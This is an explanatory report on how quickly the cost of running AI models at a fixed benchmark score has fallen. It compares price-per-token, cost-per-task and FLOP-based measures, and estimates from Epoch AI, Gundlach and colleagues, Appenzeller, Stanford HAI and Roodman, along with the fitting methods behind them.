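# How fast the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability falls each year

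## What is held fixed and what is counted

Inference means running a trained AI model to get answers from it. The price of inference at a fixed level of ability has dropped steeply since companies began selling access to large language models. The research group Epoch AI recorded an example using MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86% at $37.50 per million tokens. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% at $0.18 per million tokens, roughly 1/208 of GPT-4's price a little under two years earlier.

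Estimates of how fast the cost usually falls vary widely. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, while *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports only 1.7-fold a year for one group of low-scoring models. Some of this spread is real variation between tests and periods, but a good part of it arises because researchers use "cost" to mean different quantities, so the units have to be checked before the numbers can be compared.

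### Tokens, models and tests

Most companies that sell inference charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (what the model generates), and output usually costs more. Epoch AI combines the two into a single price per token by taking a weighted average, three parts input to one part output. A model priced at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens therefore counts as $4 per million. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) blends list prices in the same proportion. The ratio is a convention, and some workloads are very different. At the same prices, a job with nine output tokens for every input token would cost $9.20 per million tokens.

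An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Any company with enough chips can sell access to it, so the same model can have many prices at once. Epoch AI uses the median price across sellers. Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest, and they argue that competition keeps open-weight prices close to the cost of the hardware. That would make these prices a better guide to technical progress than the prices of models with only one seller.

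A reasoning model generates a long series of reasoning tokens before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, the user does not see these tokens as part of the answer, but OpenAI bills them as output. A user can therefore be charged for thousands of tokens for a one-line reply.

Four tests, or benchmarks, matter most in what follows:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, from school subjects to law and medicine.
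- GPQA Diamond: multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level.
- AIME: a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. Gundlach and colleagues use mock papers written in its style.
- SWE-bench Verified: real software problems, which the model has to fix by changing the code.

The capability threshold is the score that a researcher holds fixed while tracking the cost of reaching it over time. For example, "GPT-4 level on MMLU" is a threshold of 86%, and any later model that scores 86% or more has reached it, even if that model is much better at other things.

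A benchmark score holds capability only approximately fixed. Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond evaluations with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices, and the scores differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. A model near the threshold can therefore pass in one evaluation and miss in another. Developers may also have trained on a test's questions, knowingly or by accident. If so, a cheap model can reach the score without the general ability it used to indicate, and the measured decline in cost overstates the real one.

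Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses at inference. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies six leading models on five hard benchmarks and reports that different tasks respond to different ways of using extra computation. Strictly, then, a score belongs to a model together with a token budget. This hardly mattered for older models that answered straight away, but a reasoning model with the same parameters can sit at several points on a chart of cost against score.

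### Three meanings of "cost"

The first quantity is the price per token, which anyone can read off a price list. The second is the cost per task, where a task might be one question or one complete run of a benchmark:

cost per task = price per token × tokens used

Researchers apply this formula slightly differently. Gundlach and colleagues multiply the number of tokens of each kind by the price for that kind, while Zhu multiplies a model's posted price by its number of output tokens. Both methods depend on the token count, which varies between models even on identical text because they divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI warns customers in its guidance that a lower price per million tokens does not necessarily mean a lower total cost.

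The third quantity leaves money out. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations that a chip does, or could do, in a second. For a language model the usual approximation is:

FLOP per task ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens used

The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Erdil (2025) bases his account of serving costs on this count in *Inference economics of language models*. The tokens include both the prompt and the output, as in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025).

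"Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. These mixture-of-experts models divide parts of the network into many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through a few of them. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight Chinese model that uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. About 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters are active, so a token takes around 6 billion FLOP instead of 60 billion.

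The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, which takes more work as the text gets longer. By the formula in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), for a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds about 1% to the work per token after 1,000 tokens of text and becomes comparable to the work the rule counts only at roughly 100,000 tokens. The rule is therefore a good approximation for exam questions but a poor one for an agent that has read a large code base.

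The three quantities can move in different directions. Take three invented offers, all of which reach the same score:

| Offer | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Active parameters | FLOP per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first year | $10.00 | 1,000 | 1.0 cent | 100 billion | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| B, second year | $2.00 | 20,000 | 4.0 cents | 40 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
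| C, third year | $0.40 | 20,000 | 0.8 cents | 40 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

A answers directly. B is a smaller reasoning model whose price per token is a fifth of A's, but it uses twenty times as many tokens, so each question costs four times as much. C is the same model as B a year later, after the seller has switched to cheaper chips and accepted a smaller profit. From A to C, the price per token fell 25-fold, but the cost per question fell only from 1 cent to 0.8 cents, and the computation per question rose eightfold.

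This is why Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study of prices per token. The example also shows how the cost in dollars can fall with no change in the arithmetic. Cheaper chips and thinner profits are two ways this can happen, and Erdil's model of a single chip includes another. To produce a token, the chip has to do the arithmetic and read the model's parameters from memory. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed. Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and reads 3 trillion bytes a second, and the model has 50 billion parameters of two bytes each, all active. Reading the parameters takes about 33 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.1 milliseconds. With one user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory and produces 30 tokens a second. With about 330 users at once, the chip can use a single reading of the parameters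 for all of them and produce 10,000 tokens a second, the most its FLOP/s allow. The chip time per token falls more than 300-fold, with no change in the FLOP per token.

Everything above concerns the cost of reaching a given score. The cost of running whichever model is best at the moment has risen, by between 3-fold and 18-fold a year according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the best models have become larger and reason at greater length. A company's inference bill may well grow even as every fixed task on it gets cheaper.

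### Fitting a line to record lows

Most estimates of the decline use some version of the procedure in Epoch AI's study. The researcher picks a test and a threshold, then goes through the models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the threshold at a lower price than every earlier model that did. For GPT-4's score on MMLU, there were five of these record-low models: GPT-4 itself at $37.50, GPT-4 Turbo at $15 in November 2023, GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 ten days later, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88% in June 2024, but it cost $6, more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it is excluded. If a seller cuts the price of an existing model, the new price counts as a new entry.

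The next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of price against date:

ln(price) = a − b × years

A price that falls by the same percentage every month makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Epoch AI found that such a line fitted its data much better than a straight line through the prices themselves. The slope gives the annual reduction factor, e^b, which is how many times cheaper it becomes to reach the threshold in a year, so a factor of 10x means a tenth of the cost.

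For the five MMLU models, the factor is about 16x. The fit is not especially tight. The line gives a price of $66 for GPT-4, which actually cost $37.50, and $0.35 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which actually cost $0.18. Fitting only the other four models, which still meets Epoch AI's minimum, lowers the factor to about 7x, so a single cheap release can double the estimate when there are so few points.

Gundlach and colleagues hold the score fixed in a different way. They put many models with different scores into one regression,

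ln(cost of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × years

where "score" is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and they read the decline off β₂. In their main version they first drop any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and cost. This uses far more models than a list of record lows does. The price is an assumption, that cost falls at the same rate at every score, and they also run separate fits for separate ranges of scores to see how far it holds.

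The estimated rate of decline also depends on how the line is fitted. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, minimises the vertical gaps between the points and the line, as if all the error were in the prices. One can also minimise the horizontal gaps, as if all the error were in the dates, or the perpendicular distance to the line. The three methods nearly agree when the points lie close to a line, but when the points are scattered, ordinary least squares gives the shallowest slope. A LessWrong post on inference costs for hard coding tasks reports results from all three methods on the same data, from a coding benchmark called Aider Polyglot. The halving times were 2.43 months with ordinary least squares, 1.41 with perpendicular distance and 1.03 with horizontal gaps, which correspond to annual factors of about 31x, 370x and 3,200x.

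### Converting between rates

Some researchers report the fall in price as a yearly factor, some as a percentage per quarter, and some as a halving time, while economists often give the change in the logarithm of price. Each measure can be converted into the others, but halving times can make two estimates look closer than they are. If the price falls by a share *q* each quarter, then 1 − *q* of it remains, and the annual reduction factor is 1 ÷ (1 − *q*)⁴. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(annual factor).

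*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts the fall in cost per question in Epoch AI's later study at 47% a quarter. Since 53% of the cost remains after each quarter, the cost after a year is 0.53⁴, or about a thirteenth, of what it was. At that rate, the cost halves about every 3.2 months, and a job that costs $100 today would cost $7.70 in a year and 59 cents in two.

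| Annual reduction factor | Fall per quarter | Halving time | Fall in ln(price) per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 12% | 16 months | 0.53 |
| 4.7x | 32% | 5.4 months | 1.55 |
| 10x | 44% | 3.6 months | 2.30 |
| 13x | 47% | 3.2 months | 2.56 |
| 75x | 66% | 1.9 months | 4.32 |
| 900x | 82% | 1.2 months | 6.80 |

Quarterly percentages make large differences look small. Declines of 47% and 66% a quarter look fairly close, but over a year they compound to 13x and 75x. Yearly factors exaggerate change when the data cover only a few months. A price that halves in one month has an annual factor of 4,096x, even if no one has ever seen a price fall that far.

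### Why a FLOP/s cap depends on computation

A FLOP/s cap, so far only a proposal, would be a fixed legal limit on the operations per second used to run an AI system. Existing compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act, count training computation, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found none that attaches an obligation to inference. Under a cap, the most tasks a system can complete in a second is the cap divided by the FLOP per task. With a limit of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, offer A in the invented example could answer five questions a second, while B and C could each answer one every 1.6 seconds, even though C is the cheapest of the three in dollars. Only a fall in the FLOP per task would raise this maximum, so cheaper chips and lower profit margins would have no effect on it.

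## List prices per token at a fixed test score

The first widely quoted estimates of the decline came from price lists. List prices are public and old ones remain in web archives, so one person can estimate a trend in a few days. For models that answer without reasoning first, the price per token is also an acceptable proxy for the cost of an answer.

### The early figures

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published one of the first estimates in November 2024. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) used old prices from the Internet Archive to track the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021 only GPT-3 scored that high, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, reached the same score for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or 10x a year. At a score of 83, prices had fallen about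 62-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or roughly 12x a year.

Appenzeller admits that his method was rough. He looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, took a simple average of input and output prices, and warned that developers may have trained on MMLU. a16z also invests in AI companies, and the post closes by calling this a great time to be an entrepreneur. Even so, Epoch AI's price data, which a16z did not collect, supports the figure. It also lists GPT-3 at $60 in November 2021 and Llama 3.2 3B at $0.08 in September 2024, and Epoch AI's fitted line at GPT-3's MMLU score falls by about 12x a year.

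Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the same rate in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, writing that the cost of using a given level of AI falls "about 10x every 12 months" (Altman, 2025). He cited no data set but gave one example, a fall of about 150x in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

Altman's example is wrong as stated. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 at launch, a fivefold fall. After OpenAI cut GPT-4o's price, *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* (2024) put the fall at ninefold over 17 months, from $36 to $4, or about 4.7x a year. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at $0.26, about 144 times cheaper than GPT-4. That would be a fall of around 40x a year, so neither model illustrates a rate of 10x. GPT-4o mini also doesn't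 fully match GPT-4, since in Epoch AI's data it reaches GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond but not on MMLU.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives another early figure, a 280-fold fall in the price of matching GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU. The price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest model to reach that score was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The report describes this as a fall over approximately 1.5 years, but the two dates are 22 months apart. The annual rate is about 43x if the fall took 18 months and about 21x if it took 22.

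The same passage also overstates the fall in the price of scoring above 50% on GPQA, which it puts at $15 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. In Epoch AI's table, $15 is the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023, and by mid-May 2024 GPT-4o scored higher for $7.50. Starting from $7.50, the price fell about 63-fold by December, half of what the passage implies. The corresponding chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on inference cost and gives no newer figure.

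With the dates corrected, the early figures look like this:

| Source | What stays fixed | Fall in price | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 42 on MMLU | 1,000-fold | 36 months | 10x |
| Appenzeller | 83 on MMLU | 62-fold | 20 months | 12x |
| Stanford HAI | GPT-3.5's score on MMLU | 280-fold | 22 months | 21x |
| Altman, stated rate | "a given level of AI" | none given | none given | 10x |
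| Altman's example, at Epoch AI's prices | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 5-fold | 14 months | 4x |

The weighting of input against output prices makes little difference to these rates. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o after its price cut cost $2.50 and $10. The price fell 7.2-fold using Appenzeller's simple average, 8.6-fold with input weighted three to one over output, and 9-fold with input weighted four to one. The choice of test and score affects the rates far more, and Epoch AI was the first to vary it systematically.

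### Epoch AI's study of 36 prices

Epoch AI's study, published in March 2025, covers six tests: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of math problems (MATH-500 and MATH level 5), the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players.

Most of the prices came from Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI added its own records for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which make up 9 of the 36 prices in the final data. Epoch AI used the developer's price if the developer sold access to its own model, and otherwise the median price across sellers. When a price varied with text length, it used the rate for the shortest texts.

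Each time a model beat every earlier one on a test, Epoch AI used its score as a new threshold and looked for the models that set a record-low price among those scoring at or above it. It kept a trend only if it had at least four such models to fit, which left 21 trends. Prices fell by a median of 50x per year, ranging from 9x at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 900x at the level of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond.

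Few of the lines are near that median, though people often quote it as a typical rate. The fitted prices in Epoch AI's table fall by less than 20x a year for seven of the lines, by more than 150x for eight, and by something in between for the other six.

Epoch AI drew all 119 points on the 21 lines from the same 36 prices, so the lines are not separate measurements. Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft that cost $0.12, is the last point on nine of the lines. If it had cost $0.24, the 900x figure would have been about 300x.

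To check whether the decline was speeding up, Epoch AI kept only the models that set record-low prices from January 2024 onwards, and the median decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. It reads this as a recent acceleration but warns that the fastest declines may not last. The warning seems right, because these shorter fits cover 13 months at most. The small, low-priced models Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini all came out between March and July 2024. In a window this short, a one-off wave of small models would be indistinguishable from an acceleration.

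In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* summarized the study much more cautiously, as a drop of more than 10x in the price per token between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold drop over two years is only about 3x a year, so this figure is best read as a minimum.

A model with a lower price per token might use more tokens to reach the same score, so token prices alone could overstate how fast costs fall. Epoch AI used token counts from its own benchmark runs to estimate six of the trends both by price per token and by the cost of the whole evaluation. The gap was largest at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell by 400x a year and the evaluation cost by 200x. If both trends follow the same models, the models that set record-low prices used about twice as many tokens each year as the year before.

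At these speeds, a factor of two changes the halving time only from 1.4 months to 1.6. The choice of models matters nearly as much. The price per token at the same threshold falls by about 250x a year in the main table, compared with 400x in the check, presumably because the check could include only models that Epoch AI had run itself. So for models without long reasoning, the price per token seems to have been a fair guide to the cost of a test.

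### Why the same prices give both 26x and 40x

Epoch AI's headline example is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, 33%. It reports that the price of reaching this score fell by 40x a year. These are the six record-low models, with the price that each actually had and the price on the fitted line:

| Date | Model | Score | Actual price | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
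| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The first and last dates are 21 months, or 1.75 years, apart. The fitted price falls from $53.03 to $0.08, a factor of about 660, which is about 40 per year (660^(1/1.75)). The actual price falls from $37.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 310, which is about 26 per year (310^(1/1.75)).

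The least-squares line is steeper than a line drawn straight from GPT-4 to Phi 4 because it is fitted to all six models, including the four in between. Of those four, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large cost three to four times as much as the line predicts, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came slightly later, cost well under half the predicted price. This drop in the middle tilts the line, so it starts above GPT-4's real price and ends below Phi 4's.

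Both figures are valid. The 26x depends only on the prices at two dates, while the 40x is an estimate of a trend and assumes that the price fell at a steady rate. It didn't. The price fell 2.5-fold in the first eight months, 115-fold in the next six (from $15 to $0.13), and by only one cent in the last seven. A line fitted in May 2024 would have given about 75x a year. Adding Phi 4 would then have lowered the estimate to 40x, even though Phi 4 was the cheapest model yet.

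A fitted line can also fall more slowly than the actual prices. At GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, Stanford HAI's example, actual prices fell about 21x a year from first to last, while the fitted line fell about 16x a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 at launch, twice the line's starting price of $10, and GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 three months later. The high launch price makes the first-to-last decline look faster than the trend.

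The GPQA example has two weaknesses of its own. Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond result for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so it assumed the same score as the June version, which had performed similarly on other tests. The threshold is also low, since guessing among the four options scores about 25%. Epoch AI's GPQA scores usually have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so Claude 3 Haiku, which qualifies with exactly 33%, could easily have missed the threshold. This matters little, because the fit without Haiku still gives about 40x.

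A buyer who moved from GPT-4 to Phi 4 also got a better model, which scored 53% instead of 33%. The method does not account for this 20-point gain. A model that scored exactly 33% might have been even cheaper, but nobody was selling one.

### How much the estimates confirm each other

Stanford HAI's 280-fold fall matches Epoch AI's table, where the price for GPT-3.5's score on MMLU drops from $20.00 on 30 November 2022 to $0.07 on 3 October 2024. Stanford HAI worked with Epoch AI on the analysis, took its prices from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, and weighted input and output prices as Epoch AI did. The 280-fold figure compares the first and last prices on one of Epoch AI's 21 lines, so it is not independent evidence for Epoch AI's range of 9x to 900x.

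Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimates are among the lowest, also used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. Because the underlying price data are largely the same, most of the difference between their rates and Epoch AI's must come from the choice of models and the method.

Appenzeller collected his own prices, so his estimate and Epoch AI's provide some check on each other. At GPT-3's level, he found that prices fell 10x a year, and Epoch AI found about 12x. But both took their prices from the same companies' price lists, so their agreement is mostly evidence that they copied the figures correctly. It doesn't show whether those prices followed the cost of running the models.

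In 20 of Epoch AI's 21 lines, OpenAI set the first price, usually for a model that had just taken the lead on the test in question. A company with no close competitor can charge well above its costs, and when rivals catch up, the price may fall a long way without any technical progress. Epoch AI thinks shrinking profit margins may explain some of the decline, though it found no clear evidence that they do. If they do, the true fall in costs is slower than every figure in this section, and counting more list prices would not correct the error.

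### What a price list leaves out

Appenzeller lists six causes of the decline: better chips, arithmetic with fewer bits per number, more efficient software, smaller models, better training after the main training run, and competition between companies that sell access to open-weight models. Only some of these reduce the number of operations per answer, and a price list does not show how much each cause contributed.

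The price drop in his own example can be roughly split between less computation per token and other causes. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion, all of them active in both models. At two operations per active parameter, the FLOP per token fell about 58-fold over the three years, or 3.9x a year, while the price fell 1,000-fold. The remaining factor of 17 came from cheaper or better-used hardware, lower profit margins and any other factors in the price. Only the 58-fold reduction would count under a FLOP/s cap. This is one pair of models, chosen because the second was the cheapest available, so another pair could give quite a different split.

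List prices also don't show what customers pay. Large buyers can negotiate, and sellers commonly charge less for jobs that can wait and for text they have processed recently. If such discounts have become more common, the prices customers pay have fallen faster than list prices. Long documents can also cost more per token. In June 2025 Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $2.50 on longer ones, according to the software developer Willison (2025). Epoch AI uses the price for the shortest text, so it would have recorded only the $1.25 price.

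The biggest omission from Epoch AI's price study is reasoning models, so the study no longer covers the best models. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The highest GPQA Diamond threshold in the price study is 56%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, so the study has no estimate for anything that only reasoning models can do.

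Reasoning models have also had steep price cuts. In June 2025 OpenAI lowered the price of o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Willison points out that the model did not change, and an OpenAI employee credited the cut to engineering work on the systems that run it. Because the same model used the same number of tokens, the cost of each answer also fell to a fifth.

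Different reasoning models are harder to compare by list price, because the cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens each model generates to reach it. In February 2025 OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well and cost $2.19. By list price, o1's level of ability had become 27 times cheaper within about two months of o1's full release, but the cost per answer may not have fallen by the same factor.

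## The cost of completing a test at a fixed score

To compare the cost of answers from DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, a researcher has to run both models on the same test, count the tokens each one uses and multiply by its price per token. Studies that use this method can include reasoning models because the total cost includes the tokens generated while reasoning.

The cost of completing a test can fall even when the list price per token rises. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, set to reason at length, used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, set to reason briefly, reached the same score with about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5x a year. Since the token count fell nearly ninefold, each GPT-5.2 token must have cost almost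 three times as much as an o4-mini token, so a study of list prices would have shown an increase.

List prices can also mislead someone choosing between models on a single day. When eight leading reasoning models were compared in pairs on twelve kinds of task, the model with the lower list price cost more in total in 32% of comparisons, and up to 28 times more.

### Nineteen months of archived prices

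Gundlach and colleagues built the largest data set of this kind that they knew of. They took old prices from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's pages, from April 2024 to autumn 2025, and token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark records. Epoch AI often runs a model 8 to 16 times on the same test, so Gundlach and colleagues divided the token counts by the number of runs.

The dataset excludes models with a price of zero, because these prices were mostly promotions. It also excludes price rises, because these usually happened when a cheap seller stopped offering an old model. Every other price change counts as a new data point. GPQA Diamond has the largest sample, with 138 points from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 points from 19 models.

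SWE-bench Verified was also the hardest test to price. A model fixing software rereads the same code many times, and sellers charge less for tokens they have already processed, called cached tokens. These make up a large part of the bill, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for them and used current ones. If cached tokens used to cost more, the early runs were more expensive than estimated, and the true decline is steeper. The error is probably small, because developers rarely changed the input or output price of a proprietary model after launch.

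The regression converts scores to log odds, a scale on which a rise from 50% to 73% equals a rise from 73% to 88%. Gundlach and colleagues chose this scale because scores cannot pass 100% and, in the middle of the range, rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the computation used. They ran the regression on all the data and again on only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

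| Test | Models | Annual factor | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Undominated | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | Undominated, open-weight | 4.6x | 2.2x to 9.6x | 35 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8x | 2.1x to 6.8x | 135 |
| GPQA Diamond | All open-weight | 1.2x | 0.6x to 2.4x | 72 |
| AIME | Undominated | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| AIME | Undominated, open-weight | 4.7x | 1.9x to 11.3x | 30 |
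| AIME | All | 7.0x | 3.7x to 13.2x | 109 |
| AIME | All open-weight | 2.7x | 1.4x to 5.2x | 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Undominated | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6x | 0.4x to 6.9x | 21 |

A factor below 1 means that the cost rose. The SWE-bench Verified interval is so wide that the cost of fixing software at a given score could have fallen 30-fold a year or not fallen at all. The central estimate of 4.7x is similar to the others, but it rests on 13 data points, which is weak evidence that coding follows the same trend.

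The cost of reaching a fixed score appears to have fallen about twice as fast on AIME as on GPQA Diamond, but the intervals for the two estimates overlap considerably. If the errors in the estimates were independent, the gap would be a little over one standard error. There is some other evidence for a difference. On AIME, a run costing $0.10 reached about the score that had cost $1.00 three months earlier, while on GPQA Diamond the models within a fixed budget had almost stopped improving.

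Leaving out the dominated models makes the decline steeper. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers also build models for speed or for abilities that the test doesn't measure. The selection also steepens the decline, because a model from 2025 stays in the sample only if it improves on everything before it, while a model from early 2024 had few rivals to beat. The restricted figures are right for a buyer who always switches to the best deal, but they overstate how much the typical model improved. On GPQA Diamond, the typical open-weight model was hardly better value in 2025 than in 2024.

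The same data can support much higher rates. Gundlach and colleagues ran a second set of regressions with the score as the outcome, to see how fast scores rise at a given price. Dividing the date coefficient by the price coefficient gives another estimate of how fast the price falls. For undominated models on GPQA Diamond, the coefficients are 0.68 and 0.57, so the price falls by a factor of 10^(0.68/0.57), or about 16x a year. This assumes the prices are in base-10 logarithms, since natural logarithms would make the two sets of results inconsistent. The same calculation gives about 30x a year for AIME and about 17x for SWE-bench Verified.

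The two versions differ for the same reason the three fits to Aider Polyglot did. The main regression treats all the scatter as error in the cost, while the second treats it all as error in the score. Both contain errors, so the true rate for GPQA Diamond is probably between 5x and 16x, and the headline figure of 5.3x is near the bottom of that range.

### Why these rates are lower than Epoch AI's

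Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are so far below the 9x to 900x a year in Epoch AI's 2025 price study.

Their costs reflect the growing number of tokens that newer models use. This must be part of the explanation, but probably not a large part. Epoch AI had already excluded reasoning models, whose token counts grew the most, and when it checked other models, counting tokens at most halved the rate of decline.

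Gundlach and colleagues' data also start later, in April 2024, and so miss the first price falls of a new industry. Epoch AI's record-low prices for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond suggest that the later start matters more. The price fell 75-fold in the year to March 2024, from $37.50 to $0.50. Over the next nine months it fell to $0.12, which is about 7x a year and close to the 5.3x that Gundlach and colleagues report. But a later start does not always lower the rate. Across all of Epoch AI's thresholds, the median decline was faster after January 2024 because the data then included high scores that models had only just reached.

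The third reason is that Gundlach and colleagues fitted almost ten times as many models per test, so no single release can move their estimate as much as Phi 4 moved several of Epoch AI's. Pooling also combines slow declines at low scores with fast ones at high scores, so a pooled rate of 5x is compatible with a much faster decline at the highest scores.

### The cheapest route to each score

Epoch AI studied the question again in September 2026, this time including reasoning models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. Roodman and Bye, who summarized the study, reported declines of 7x to 10x a year on the games and 16x to 19x on the mathematics tests.

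As Zhu describes the method, Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest route to each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. In symbols, the cost of score *s* at date *t* is

C(s, t) = the lowest cost per question among all available combinations of model, setting and budget that score at least s

The settings matter because they affect both a model's score and the cost of running it. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by a neuroscience software company, gives scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Luna scores 33.9 at low reasoning effort, 47.0 at high effort and 50.1 at the next setting up. Only the amount of reasoning changes between settings, not the price per token. A study that tested Luna only at its highest setting would miss that it can match an older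 model for very little money at a low setting.

The full set of lowest-cost combinations involves 87 models. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the same pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Their statement that prices have fallen 13x a year for five years relies on this coarser evidence, because the benchmark measurements cover only about three years.

Roodman and Bye give no confidence interval for the 13x figure. They call the numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but warn readers not to treat them as exact. Results vary enough between tests that a different choice of five benchmarks could easily have produced 8x or 17x. Even if the five results were similar, they would not be independent measurements, because one cheap release can set the record for lowest cost on several tests at once.

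TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the study also follows only the best offer at each moment, so it doesn't describe what companies pay on average. One reader of the summary pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so some of the decline may be a subsidy. Another argued that a business also pays for retries, software that checks the output and a person to approve it, and that these costs fall more slowly. Both objections seem fair. The subsidy would affect every estimate based on prices, while the second objection applies mostly to work less tidy than an exam question.

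### A question that went from 30 cents to 0.04 cents

Roodman and Bye estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. This 725-fold fall is about 80x a year, six times the average rate in the same study. The starting point partly explains the difference, because costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score.

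They call the January 2025 model o3, and Tabarrok (2026) repeats the name in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But OpenAI released o3-mini that month, a smaller and cheaper model, and released o3 in April. Consistent with this, o3-mini first appears in Zhu's price records in February 2025.

The cost looks more like o3's, although the date points to o3-mini. OpenAI charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, so 30 cents would pay for about 68,000 tokens, a very large number for one multiple-choice question. At o3's launch price of $40 per million, 30 cents would pay for 7,500. If the model was o3, the cost fell in less than 16 months, so the annual rate of decline was even higher. If it was o3-mini using a more typical number of tokens, the starting cost was lower and the fall was smaller.

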